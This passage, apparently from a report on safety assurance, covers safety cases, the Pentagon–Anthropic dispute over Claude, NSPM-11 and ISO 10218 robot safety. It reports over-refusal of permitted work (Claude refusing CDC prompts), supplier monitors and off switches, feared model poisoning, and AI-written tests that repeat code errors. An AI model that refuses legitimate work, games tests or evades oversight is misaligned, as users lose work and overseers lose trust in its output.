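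AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its guidance, particularly on requirements and data, may also help with reinforcement learning, the technique behind the X-62A's dogfighting software. A contractor who used AMLAS for such software would need further arguments about how the software behaves in situations that its own actions create.

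York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its environment. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, it has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, so the case for the camera model is part of the case for the boat. Engineers using SACE would look for hazards that arise even when every component works, such as a trawler's skipper who might misread the boat's hesitant turn and steer into its path. They would also have to decide what a safe state is, because a boat that stops can still drift into a ferry's path.

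*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as suited to "complex but known" domains. This is a serious limit in defence, where an enemy may change the environment by jamming radio or sending false navigation signals. JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring a team that buys a civilian autonomous system to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and test how far its performance drops. A boat with a sound safety case for surveying a British bay would need new evidence before it entered a contested strait.

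### The European Defence Agency's guidance

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a 2025 white paper from the European Defence Agency, covers similar topics. The agency helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, and the paper gives governments and companies a shared account of the relevant standards and methods, which is useful when several countries buy a system together. Unlike JSP 936, the paper does not name who must accept a risk or approve a project, because the agency has no authority over national armed forces. For the survey boat, the paper could help a contractor choose tests, but a national ministry would still have to decide whether the results were good enough.

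### What the Nimrod disaster revealed about safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years, and the ministry had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The work became a paperwork exercise because many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying.

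Safety cases have been criticised for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among the published criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and a failure to show how confident engineers are. The format encourages the bias because a contractor who has to show that a boat is safe starts from that conclusion. Defence Standard 00-056 adds to the problem by requiring a "compelling" case, which the contractor has a financial incentive to produce.

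One remedy is an independent assessor. Defence Standard 00-056 requires the contractor to have an auditor, independent of the work under audit, who checks that the company followed its safety plan. The ministry may also appoint its own independent safety auditor, who can question the plan itself. This helps only if the auditor has the time and skill to disagree. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, had failed to do its job properly.

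AI makes the auditor's job harder. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with stakeholders about certifying autonomous machinery. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria are hard to find. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of the argument to protect trade secrets. If a supplier withheld the boat's test data, for example, an auditor would not discover the problem with rain.

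Another remedy is to make doubts an explicit part of the case. The standard requires engineering work capable of finding "counter-evidence", meaning signs that a system might not meet its safety requirements. Unexpected behaviour in an autonomous system has to be analysed as possible counter-evidence. This is the most direct answer to confirmation bias, but it works best if somebody other than the case's author is responsible for challenging the case. The boat's contractor, for example, had little reason to look for rain after finding the figure of one in 10,000.

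Safety cases also have to change as experience accumulates. Contractors who support a system in service must collect reports of accidents and near misses, and check whether operations still match the case's assumptions. The standard warns that incidents involving remote systems may go unnoticed, so automatic logging is important. But if the boat never detects a kayak, its log will not record the incident, so the Navy would need a separate recording or reports from other mariners. The ministry can also decline a safety change for operational reasons, which leaves the accountable person to manage the extra risk.

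Even a good safety case involves a lot of paperwork, some of it worthwhile. The Ministry of Defence notes in its guidance that written records of safety decisions protect against high staff turnover, and a new project manager cannot question a decision that nobody wrote down. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", a name that would at least remind the author to look for danger.

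### Drafting safety cases with AI

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do some of this writing. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar et al., 2023) found that the model could produce moderately accurate safety arguments. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) instead tested whether language models could find flaws in existing cases. On two systems, the models found both known objections and plausible new ones. Finding flaws seems the more promising use, because a model that suggested "heavy rain" could help an engineer who had not thought of it, while easier drafting would not prevent another Nimrod safety case.

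Engineers still have to check that the evidence exists, that it supports the claim, and that the stated conditions match the real ones. JSP 936 warns that generative AI can produce believable errors that mislead people into poor decisions, and says a subject expert should do additional checks when AI supports an important or risky decision. Documents produced with help from AI must also state this, as the policy's foreword does. The accountable person in the ministry still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, however much of the safety case a model drafts.

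## Commercial language models in the US military

The survey boat's safety case is manageable because the boat has one job. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text to produce language and computer code, can both summarise supply reports and help plan air strikes. Companies build most of these models for general use, so somebody has to decide which military jobs a model is fit for and what evidence each job needs.

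Much of what outsiders know about the US military's use of commercial language models comes from a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes who used Claude, how the Pentagon tested it, and how the relationship between the two sides broke down.

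### What the military uses them for

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. Claude can work as an agent when it has access to software tools. The California court notes that its mistakes become riskier when it acts with little or no supervision.

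The danger of a language model's mistakes depends on the work it does. AP lists organising maintenance and supplies among the military's uses of AI, and a mistake in this kind of office work mostly wastes time or money. When a model writes software, a fault can remain in a weapon's code for years before the conditions that trigger it occur. In intelligence analysis, an officer who reads only a model's summary may never see the report that the model misread. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

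Targeting support comes closest to the use of force. According to AP, AI can shorten the time needed to identify and strike a target. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account says whether Claude helped to choose targets, which matters because a model that only advises planners may fall outside Directive 3000.09.

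Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining targets, but that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

### How the Pentagon tests a model

Before a new Claude model enters operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its behaviour. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. This account comes from Anthropic's declaration to the California court, but the government also relied on that declaration in its arguments.

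A deployed Claude model does not change. Engineers can't patch it like ordinary software, so any improvement means training a replacement, which goes through the tests again. The arrangement's strengths are that the testers are independent of the maker and repeat the tests after every change. However, the court's order describes the method without giving scores, so it does not show how often Claude failed or on which tasks.

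Under the 3/n rule described earlier, if evaluators tried 3,000 prompts in such tests and Claude wrongly refused none, they could claim with 95% confidence that it wrongly refuses fewer than one prompt in 1,000. A headquarters that sends 10,000 prompts a day might still get up to ten wrong refusals daily. This estimate applies only if the real prompts resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful for a tool whose main attraction is that staff can ask it anything.

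In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A refusal that is sensible for an anonymous member of the public can obstruct a government scientist.

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains it to follow human intentions, runs monitors that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and sets a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitor can only record a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means. The limits at the centre of the dispute were therefore promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no direct way to check whether the Pentagon kept them.

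### How the dispute unfolded

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

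Mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator in the talks, took the question as a sign that the company might cut off its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect the exchange to the Maduro operation and the contractor to Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

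Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

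The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March Michael, who had just described Anthropic as hostile in an official memo, emailed the company about new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

Other developers appear to have been more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reported to be in that deal as "safety theater". He runs a competitor, so his verdict is weak evidence of whether the layer works. If OpenAI's contract follows Hegseth's January order, it permits any lawful use, but the reported safety layer suggests that such a contract can still include technical safeguards.

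### Who should decide what a model is used for

Anthropic's best argument rests on evidence of how its models behave. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected this behaviour, including the models' failure modes, and were not a challenge to the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer that knows where its product fails ought to say so, and a customer who disagrees can buy something else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

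This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Tests can in principle establish whether Claude chooses targets reliably. Anthropic warned of a technical risk in surveillance too, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also objected that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It may be right, though knowing a model well gives a company no special authority over what the law should permit.

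The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide which lawful operations to carry out, not an unelected company such as Anthropic. Congress, courts and voters can hold those leaders and officers to account. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. If so, an officer with only minutes to act would have depended on a supplier's answer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that supports the government's position, argues that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates this kind of uncertainty.

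The government is right that it should decide whether a lawful operation goes ahead, but a clause permitting a lawful task is no evidence that a model can do it well. Once the Pentagon removes a supplier's limits, only the law, Pentagon policy and the officer who sets the agent's permissions limit what the agent may do. The Pentagon's own testers have to find the failures that the supplier was warning about.

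### Two courts and two laws

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

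The California court also found fault with the risk assessment. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write it, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon could not rely on its own tests of each new model to catch hidden biases.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority held that the government need not show a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths,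 according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included the refused prompts of 2025, although Anthropic had since resolved that problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

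The majority is right that a refusal at the wrong moment is dangerous whatever the supplier intended. But every developer shapes its model through training, and every language model is hard to predict. Under the majority's reasoning, training a model to refuse tasks it does badly could count against its developer, even though this is often good engineering.

Both rulings currently stand, because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts. Contractors must remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

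On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits that the California court says Anthropic insisted on keeping.

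### What NSPM-11 means for safety updates

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, is meant to prevent such disputes in future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading as well, so an off switch that the government has approved may be acceptable.

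The main penalty is contract termination. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The government also wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

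Claude Gov seems to have met the technical requirement already. The California court accepted that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model.

The approval rule prevents suppliers from replacing a tested model with an untested one, so the Pentagon's test evidence still applies to the version troops are using. But the rule also delays safety updates. If a supplier discovers that its model sometimes swaps latitude and longitude when reading an old map format, for example, it cannot switch the model off or install a replacement by itself, and the Pentagon has to test the replacement before approving it. Until then, troops will be using a model with a known fault unless an officer withdraws it. NSPM-11 leaves the government free to do that, but the officer has to hear about the fault first. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to report faults promptly, and should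 name someone who can suspend the model the same day.

The memorandum's likely effect on a supplier's own safeguards depends on how each one works:

| Safeguard | Likely position under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Acceptable if the government knows about the refusals and approves the model, though the D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes this risky for the supplier |
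| A monitor that only records risk scores | Acceptable, because it cannot interfere with the system |
| A monitor that blocks requests | Acceptable if the government approves or controls it |
| An off switch held by the supplier | Ruled out unless the government has agreed to it |
| A contract clause forbidding some lawful uses | Gives the supplier no technical control, but conflicts with Hegseth's January order |

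Suppliers may respond by training fewer refusals into military models, and useful ones may be lost. For example, a model that withholds a target's coordinates when its sources conflict, and prompts an analyst to check them, protects the people who rely on it. The Pentagon could keep such behaviour by writing the refusals it wants into the specification and testing for them. Nobody could plausibly treat these refusals as a supplier's veto, because the customer would have ordered them as safety features.

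### Code written by AI

The Pentagon has set more detailed rules for models that write software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that its "Accelerated Mission Software" instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. The 37-page document encourages the use of AI but classes AI-written code as "unverified input". This code must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand, and developers remain fully accountable for it.

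A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety, but somebody first has to recognise which functions are critical. For example, an agent tidying up a supply program might rewrite a shared routine that converts miles to kilometres. If a weapon's range calculation uses the same routine, the change is critical to safety even though it looks administrative.

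Agents can also write code faster than people can carefully review it. As a hypothetical example, if an agent wrote 2,000 lines an hour and a careful reviewer could check 200, each agent would need ten reviewers. A smaller team would probably start approving code just because it looked right, much as Patriot crews learned to trust their screens.

The rules also cover automated tests written by AI, according to MeriTalk. This is sensible because a model that misinterprets a requirement may write faulty code and then a test with the same error, so the code passes. A reviewer who compares the test with the original requirement may notice the error.

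Developers may not enter non-public code or documents into AI services unless those services run on Pentagon systems and are approved. For proprietary software, suppliers must also promise not to use government data or prompts to train public models or other models outside the department, and must let designated authorities audit how people use the service. Before deployment, the Pentagon's component organisations must set risk requirements for each use and check that performance is good enough, and they must keep monitoring it afterwards.

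Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The record resembles a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If engineers find that one version of a model often mishandles dates, they can look up which programs it helped to write and check those first. The record would also help contractors who have to remove a banned supplier's work. Trade associations told the California court that the Anthropic order had left their members without clear guidance on products containing Anthropic-assisted work.

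## A robot that shares its workspace with people

A robot arm on an assembly line has a narrower job than a language model, and engineers can measure most of the ways it might hurt someone. On a gearbox line, for example, an arm might work opposite a person. A camera and a trained model find the next metal housing in a bin, learned software plans the motion, and the arm holds the housing while the worker fits the bearings. The arm weighs 30 kg, moves at up to 1 m/s and has no fence around it.

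The main standard for robots that share a workspace with people is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2011 edition had little on shared workspaces, so in 2016 ISO published a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions chapter by chapter and finds that the 2025 edition incorporates most of the specification.

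The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that can safely bump into people becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

### Maker, integrator and employer

RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that Part 1 of the standard is for robot makers and Part 2 is for system integrators. The maker checks the arm's safety functions and documents each one's reliability and response time. The integrator combines the arm with a gripper, a camera, a program and workpieces, then assesses the risks of the finished application. The employer (the "user" in the standard) runs the cell, trains the staff and maintains the equipment.

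These roles can overlap. A factory whose own engineers buy an arm and set it up is both integrator and employer. The roles can also overlap, less visibly, when the application changes. If the gearbox factory switches from rounded housings to sharp-edged brackets, somebody has to do the integrator's work again, even though the arm is the same. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and the legal duties come from legislation.

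### Finding the hazards

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 refers integrators to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, for the method of risk assessment. Under that method, they define the limits of the machine, identify its hazards, estimate each risk and decide whether to reduce it. ISO 10218 adds material specific to robots, including a list of 22 tasks to examine, up from ten in 2011. The list runs from commissioning to disposal and includes changes to the application and its software. ISO (2025) also extends the assessment to misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee.

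For the gearbox cell, part of the result might look like this:

| Situation | What could happen | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| The worker fits a bearing | The arm traps a hand against the housing | Limits on force and speed |
| Someone walks up while the arm is moving fast | The arm hits the person's head or chest | Slowing and stopping at a distance |
| The worker reaches into the bin to free a jammed part | The gripper closes on a finger | A stop, and no restart without a deliberate reset |
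| A technician changes the gripper | The arm sags or starts unexpectedly | Brakes that hold without power; a locked power switch |
| The factory connects the cell to its network | An intruder raises the speed limit | Access controls on the safety settings |

The integrator then rates how bad each outcome could be. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* offers a severity scale running from contact that only startles the operator, through cuts and crushing, to fractures. It takes into account US accident data, in which finger amputations are common.

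As in the British defence standard, design changes such as rounder edges and softer surfaces come first, then guards and sensors, and finally warnings and training.

### Safety functions and performance levels

Safety functions include an emergency stop, a speed limit and a monitored standstill. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011.

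A performance level grades how reliably a safety function works. The bands come from another standard, ISO 13849-1, and count dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The required level depends partly on the robot's class. A Class I robot has an arm of no more than 10 kg, moves no faster than 0.25 m/s and pushes with no more than 50 newtons (N), about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Its safety functions need level b. The 30 kg gearbox arm exceeds the mass limit, so it is Class II and needs level d. The 2011 edition generally required level d for every robot, so the change makes Class I robots cheaper to safeguard but allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures.

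At the highest failure rate that level d permits, a safety function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. A company with 1,000 such functions, each running 4,000 hours a year, could still expect up to four dangerous failures a year. Not all of them would injure someone, because a failed stop function does harm only if a person needs it before anyone notices the fault.

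Proving level d by testing alone would take far too long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from component data and lower it with duplicate channels and automatic self-checks. This works well for relays and scanners, whose faults engineers understand. But a stop can meet level d even if the integrator chose the wrong limit. If it triggers at half a metre and the arm needs more than a metre to stop, it will not protect people, even when every component works.

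### Limiting the force of contact

One way to share a space is to let the arm touch people, but only gently. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the arm bumps a body part that can move away. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against something, such as the edge of a bench.

The limits come from research on pain and injury. The German statutory accident insurers' research institute searched the literature and databases for injuries from external force, and used the results to set initial limits for impact, clamping and pressure across a simple model of the body. A project with medical researchers then mapped the human pain threshold, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. ISO 10218 now lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body.

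*Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024) states that the load limit is based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. If this percentile has its usual meaning, about three-quarters of the people tested felt pain at or below the limit. The limit can still protect workers from injury, because the onset of pain is not an injury. But a company that tells its staff the arm "cannot hurt" them claims more than the research supports.

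A force limit can be turned into a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the body region as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact. This gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Here F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 10 kg and the permitted force is 280 N. For a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the top speed is about 1.4 m/s. For a chest of 40 kg and 25,000 N/m, it falls to 0.6 m/s, because the chest is harder to push aside. If the hand is lying on the bench and cannot move, the formula gives 0.3 m/s.

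The integrator also has to measure the force and pressure of contact. A technician places a measuring device where a body part might be and lets the arm hit it. The device has a spring and a layer of damping material to imitate the body's stiffness. The integrator has to pick the places where contact would be worst, which takes experience. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that simulation could help find them. The standard also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head.

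Force limiting suits slow, light work. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or ordinary fencing will often remain better at higher speeds. The gearbox cell could combine force limiting with separation monitoring, so that the arm moves fast when nobody is near and slowly while the worker fits a bearing.

### Keeping a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot must stop before they meet. The formula for the minimum distance is now a binding part of the standard:

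distance = human travel + robot travel before reaction + robot stopping distance + intrusion allowance + sensor and robot position uncertainty

Human travel is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time, because the person keeps walking until the arm is still. The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while it moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop. The right-hand column shows the result if a slower AI vision system adds 0.2 s to the reaction time.

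| Part of the distance | Fast sensor | Slower AI vision |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot travel before reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Robot stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total position uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.19 m | 1.71 m |

The slower vision system's extra fifth of a second adds 52 cm to the required distance, because the person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s. The larger radius about doubles the floor area of the circle. To avoid using the extra floor space, the factory could halve the arm's speed to 0.5 m/s. If the brakes slow the arm at the same rate, the stopping time halves and the stopping distance falls to about 4 cm, which reduces the required distance with the slower vision system to 1.21 m.

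The assumed walking speed also strongly affects the distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used 0.8 m/s for a person in a small workspace, which would reduce the 1.19 m to 0.87 m. According to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*, the general machinery standard on safety distances uses 2.0 m/s in some cases, which would increase the 1.19 m to 1.35 m. The integrator needs to justify the chosen speed, because a worker hurrying to fix a jam may walk faster than assumed.

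Cautious assumptions also make the robot stop when nobody is in danger. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tried to reduce these stops by predicting the closest approach from the person's acceleration as well as their speed. Their filter uses the same kind of barrier function as the X-62A's. In simulations and on a real arm, the average deviation from the planned path was 63% lower with the better of their two versions than with the other. This mainly improves productivity, but it could also improve safety, because workers who lose time to unnecessary stops have a reason to bypass the sensor.

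### A learned planner and a separate safety controller

In the usual architecture, the learned software in the gearbox cell chooses the motion but cannot change the limits. It sends a path to the robot's ordinary controller. A separate safety controller, built to level d, reads a laser scanner and the arm's position sensors, and stops the arm if it moves too fast or a person comes too close. This is run-time assurance, an old idea in factories. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) described a safety system that tracked people with laser scanners, calculated the safe distance and sent stop and restart commands to the robot's controller.

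*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) shows a sensible way to use learning in this design. Cameras track where people walk, and software uses the resulting heat map to propose new zones and compare them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. The scanner still enforces the zones. The arm stops when someone enters the inner zone and runs at normal speed when the outer zone is clear. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. With boundaries at 1.2 m and 2.2 m, for example, it would run at half speed when a person is 1.7 m away. If the heat map is wrong, the proposed zones may be inefficient, but a person who checks the new boundaries against the formula can reject unsafe ones.

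Letting the trained model detect people by itself would be much harder. If someone approached the arm ten times an hour, even a very good model that missed only one approach in 100,000 would fail about once in 10,000 hours, or 100 times as often as level d allows. The comparison is rough because performance levels mainly describe equipment faults rather than errors in interpreting images, but the gap is large. Most companies stay with simpler devices. In a survey of 50 participants, Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety Study AI Innovation Center* (2025) found that more than 40% used laser scanners, light curtains and limits on the robot's axes or space, while fewer than 5% mentioned touch-sensitive robot skin.

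As with the X-62A's safety system, the separation limits still hold after engineers retrain the planner, if nothing else changes. The 2025 standard requires checksums, short codes that show whether someone has altered the safety settings. The contact measurements may not hold, because a retrained planner may move the arm's elbow past a shelf that it never used to approach, creating a trapping point that nobody measured. The integrator should either set the safety controller to block such paths or measure again.

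COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol that uses a high-speed camera, validates only the arm's ability to keep its distance from people. The risk assessment has to come first because a sensor can pass this test even when the main danger in the cell is a falling housing.

### What the accident records show

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of robot injury claims so far. Of the 1,076 claims, 85% involved no more than a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims and overexertion 21%. Falls, slips and trips caused 11% of the claims but 30% of the costs. At least 19% of the claims involved a robot without power. Better separation monitoring would do little to prevent injuries such as a back strain from lifting a gripper.

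The number of claims per year fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. However, they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts, and the data do not include the number of robots in use. The fall therefore does not show how the risk to an individual worker changed.

The reviewers also classified 76% of the claims as collaborative, but this figure is weak evidence about modern fenceless arms. They inferred it from accounts of one to three sentences, and in more than half the cases they could not tell whether the robot had a cage. The category also covered tasks such as welding and handling materials, and many of the claims date from before fenceless arms became common.

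Severe injuries are rarer and of a different kind. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 severe accidents in US federal reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. The study recommends sensors that can detect individual hands and feet. A floor scanner operating at shin height detects a person's legs but can miss a hand reaching over the bench.

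South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Manufacturing accounted for 96% of them, only slightly more than its 89% share of the country's industrial robots.

Temporary workers deserve particular attention. In Ohio, temporary-help agencies accounted for 114 of the 158 claims in the service sector, and 98 of those 114 involved people working in manufacturing. An integrator may assume that everyone near the arm has had the training, but a temporary worker on their first day is the least likely to have had it.

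### Trust, stress and workload

Accident records contain almost no information about how it feels to work beside a robot. Mental and behavioural disorders make up eight of the 1,516 diagnoses in the Ohio claims, and a worker who is tense all day but not ill or injured has no grounds for a claim. The standard sets limits for 29 regions of the body but none for stress. That is a serious gap for Industry 5.0, which is supposed to start from the worker's needs.

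The evidence on physical workload is fairly encouraging. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that linked exposure to robots with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. But a job with less lifting may be no less stressful, because a worker who carries fewer housings may still feel hurried by an arm that is always ready with the next one.

*OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* (Heinold, Funk and colleagues, 2023) covers both physical and mental aspects. It combines five systematic reviews and meta-analyses of 492 primary studies with workers' expectations of robots in industrial use cases. These expectations are important because they affect how workers behave near the arm. A worker may reach in before the arm has stopped if they trust it too much, or lean away from it for a whole shift and get a sore back if they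 trust it too little.

Force measurements don't detect either problem. An employer could look for both by running the gearbox cell at several speeds during a trial, asking the workers about strain and confidence, and recording how often they flinch or reach in early. The fastest speed that meets the standard may be too fast for people to work beside for eight hours.

### Arms on wheels and robots that fall over

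The method works best when the robot stays in one place, because an integrator can walk around the gearbox cell and find every edge where the arm might trap a hand. An arm on a moving base encounters new benches, doorways and people all day. ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards from mobility when integrators mount an arm on a mobile platform or driverless truck, so they need other standards for the driving. Combining the standards is not simple, because the speeds of the base and the arm add together. If the base drives at 1.0 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 1.0 m/s, the distance in the first example grows from 1.19 m to 1.44 m, even if the base can brake as quickly as the arm. A heavy base probably brakes more slowly, which increases the distance further, as does uncertainty about the base's position on the floor.

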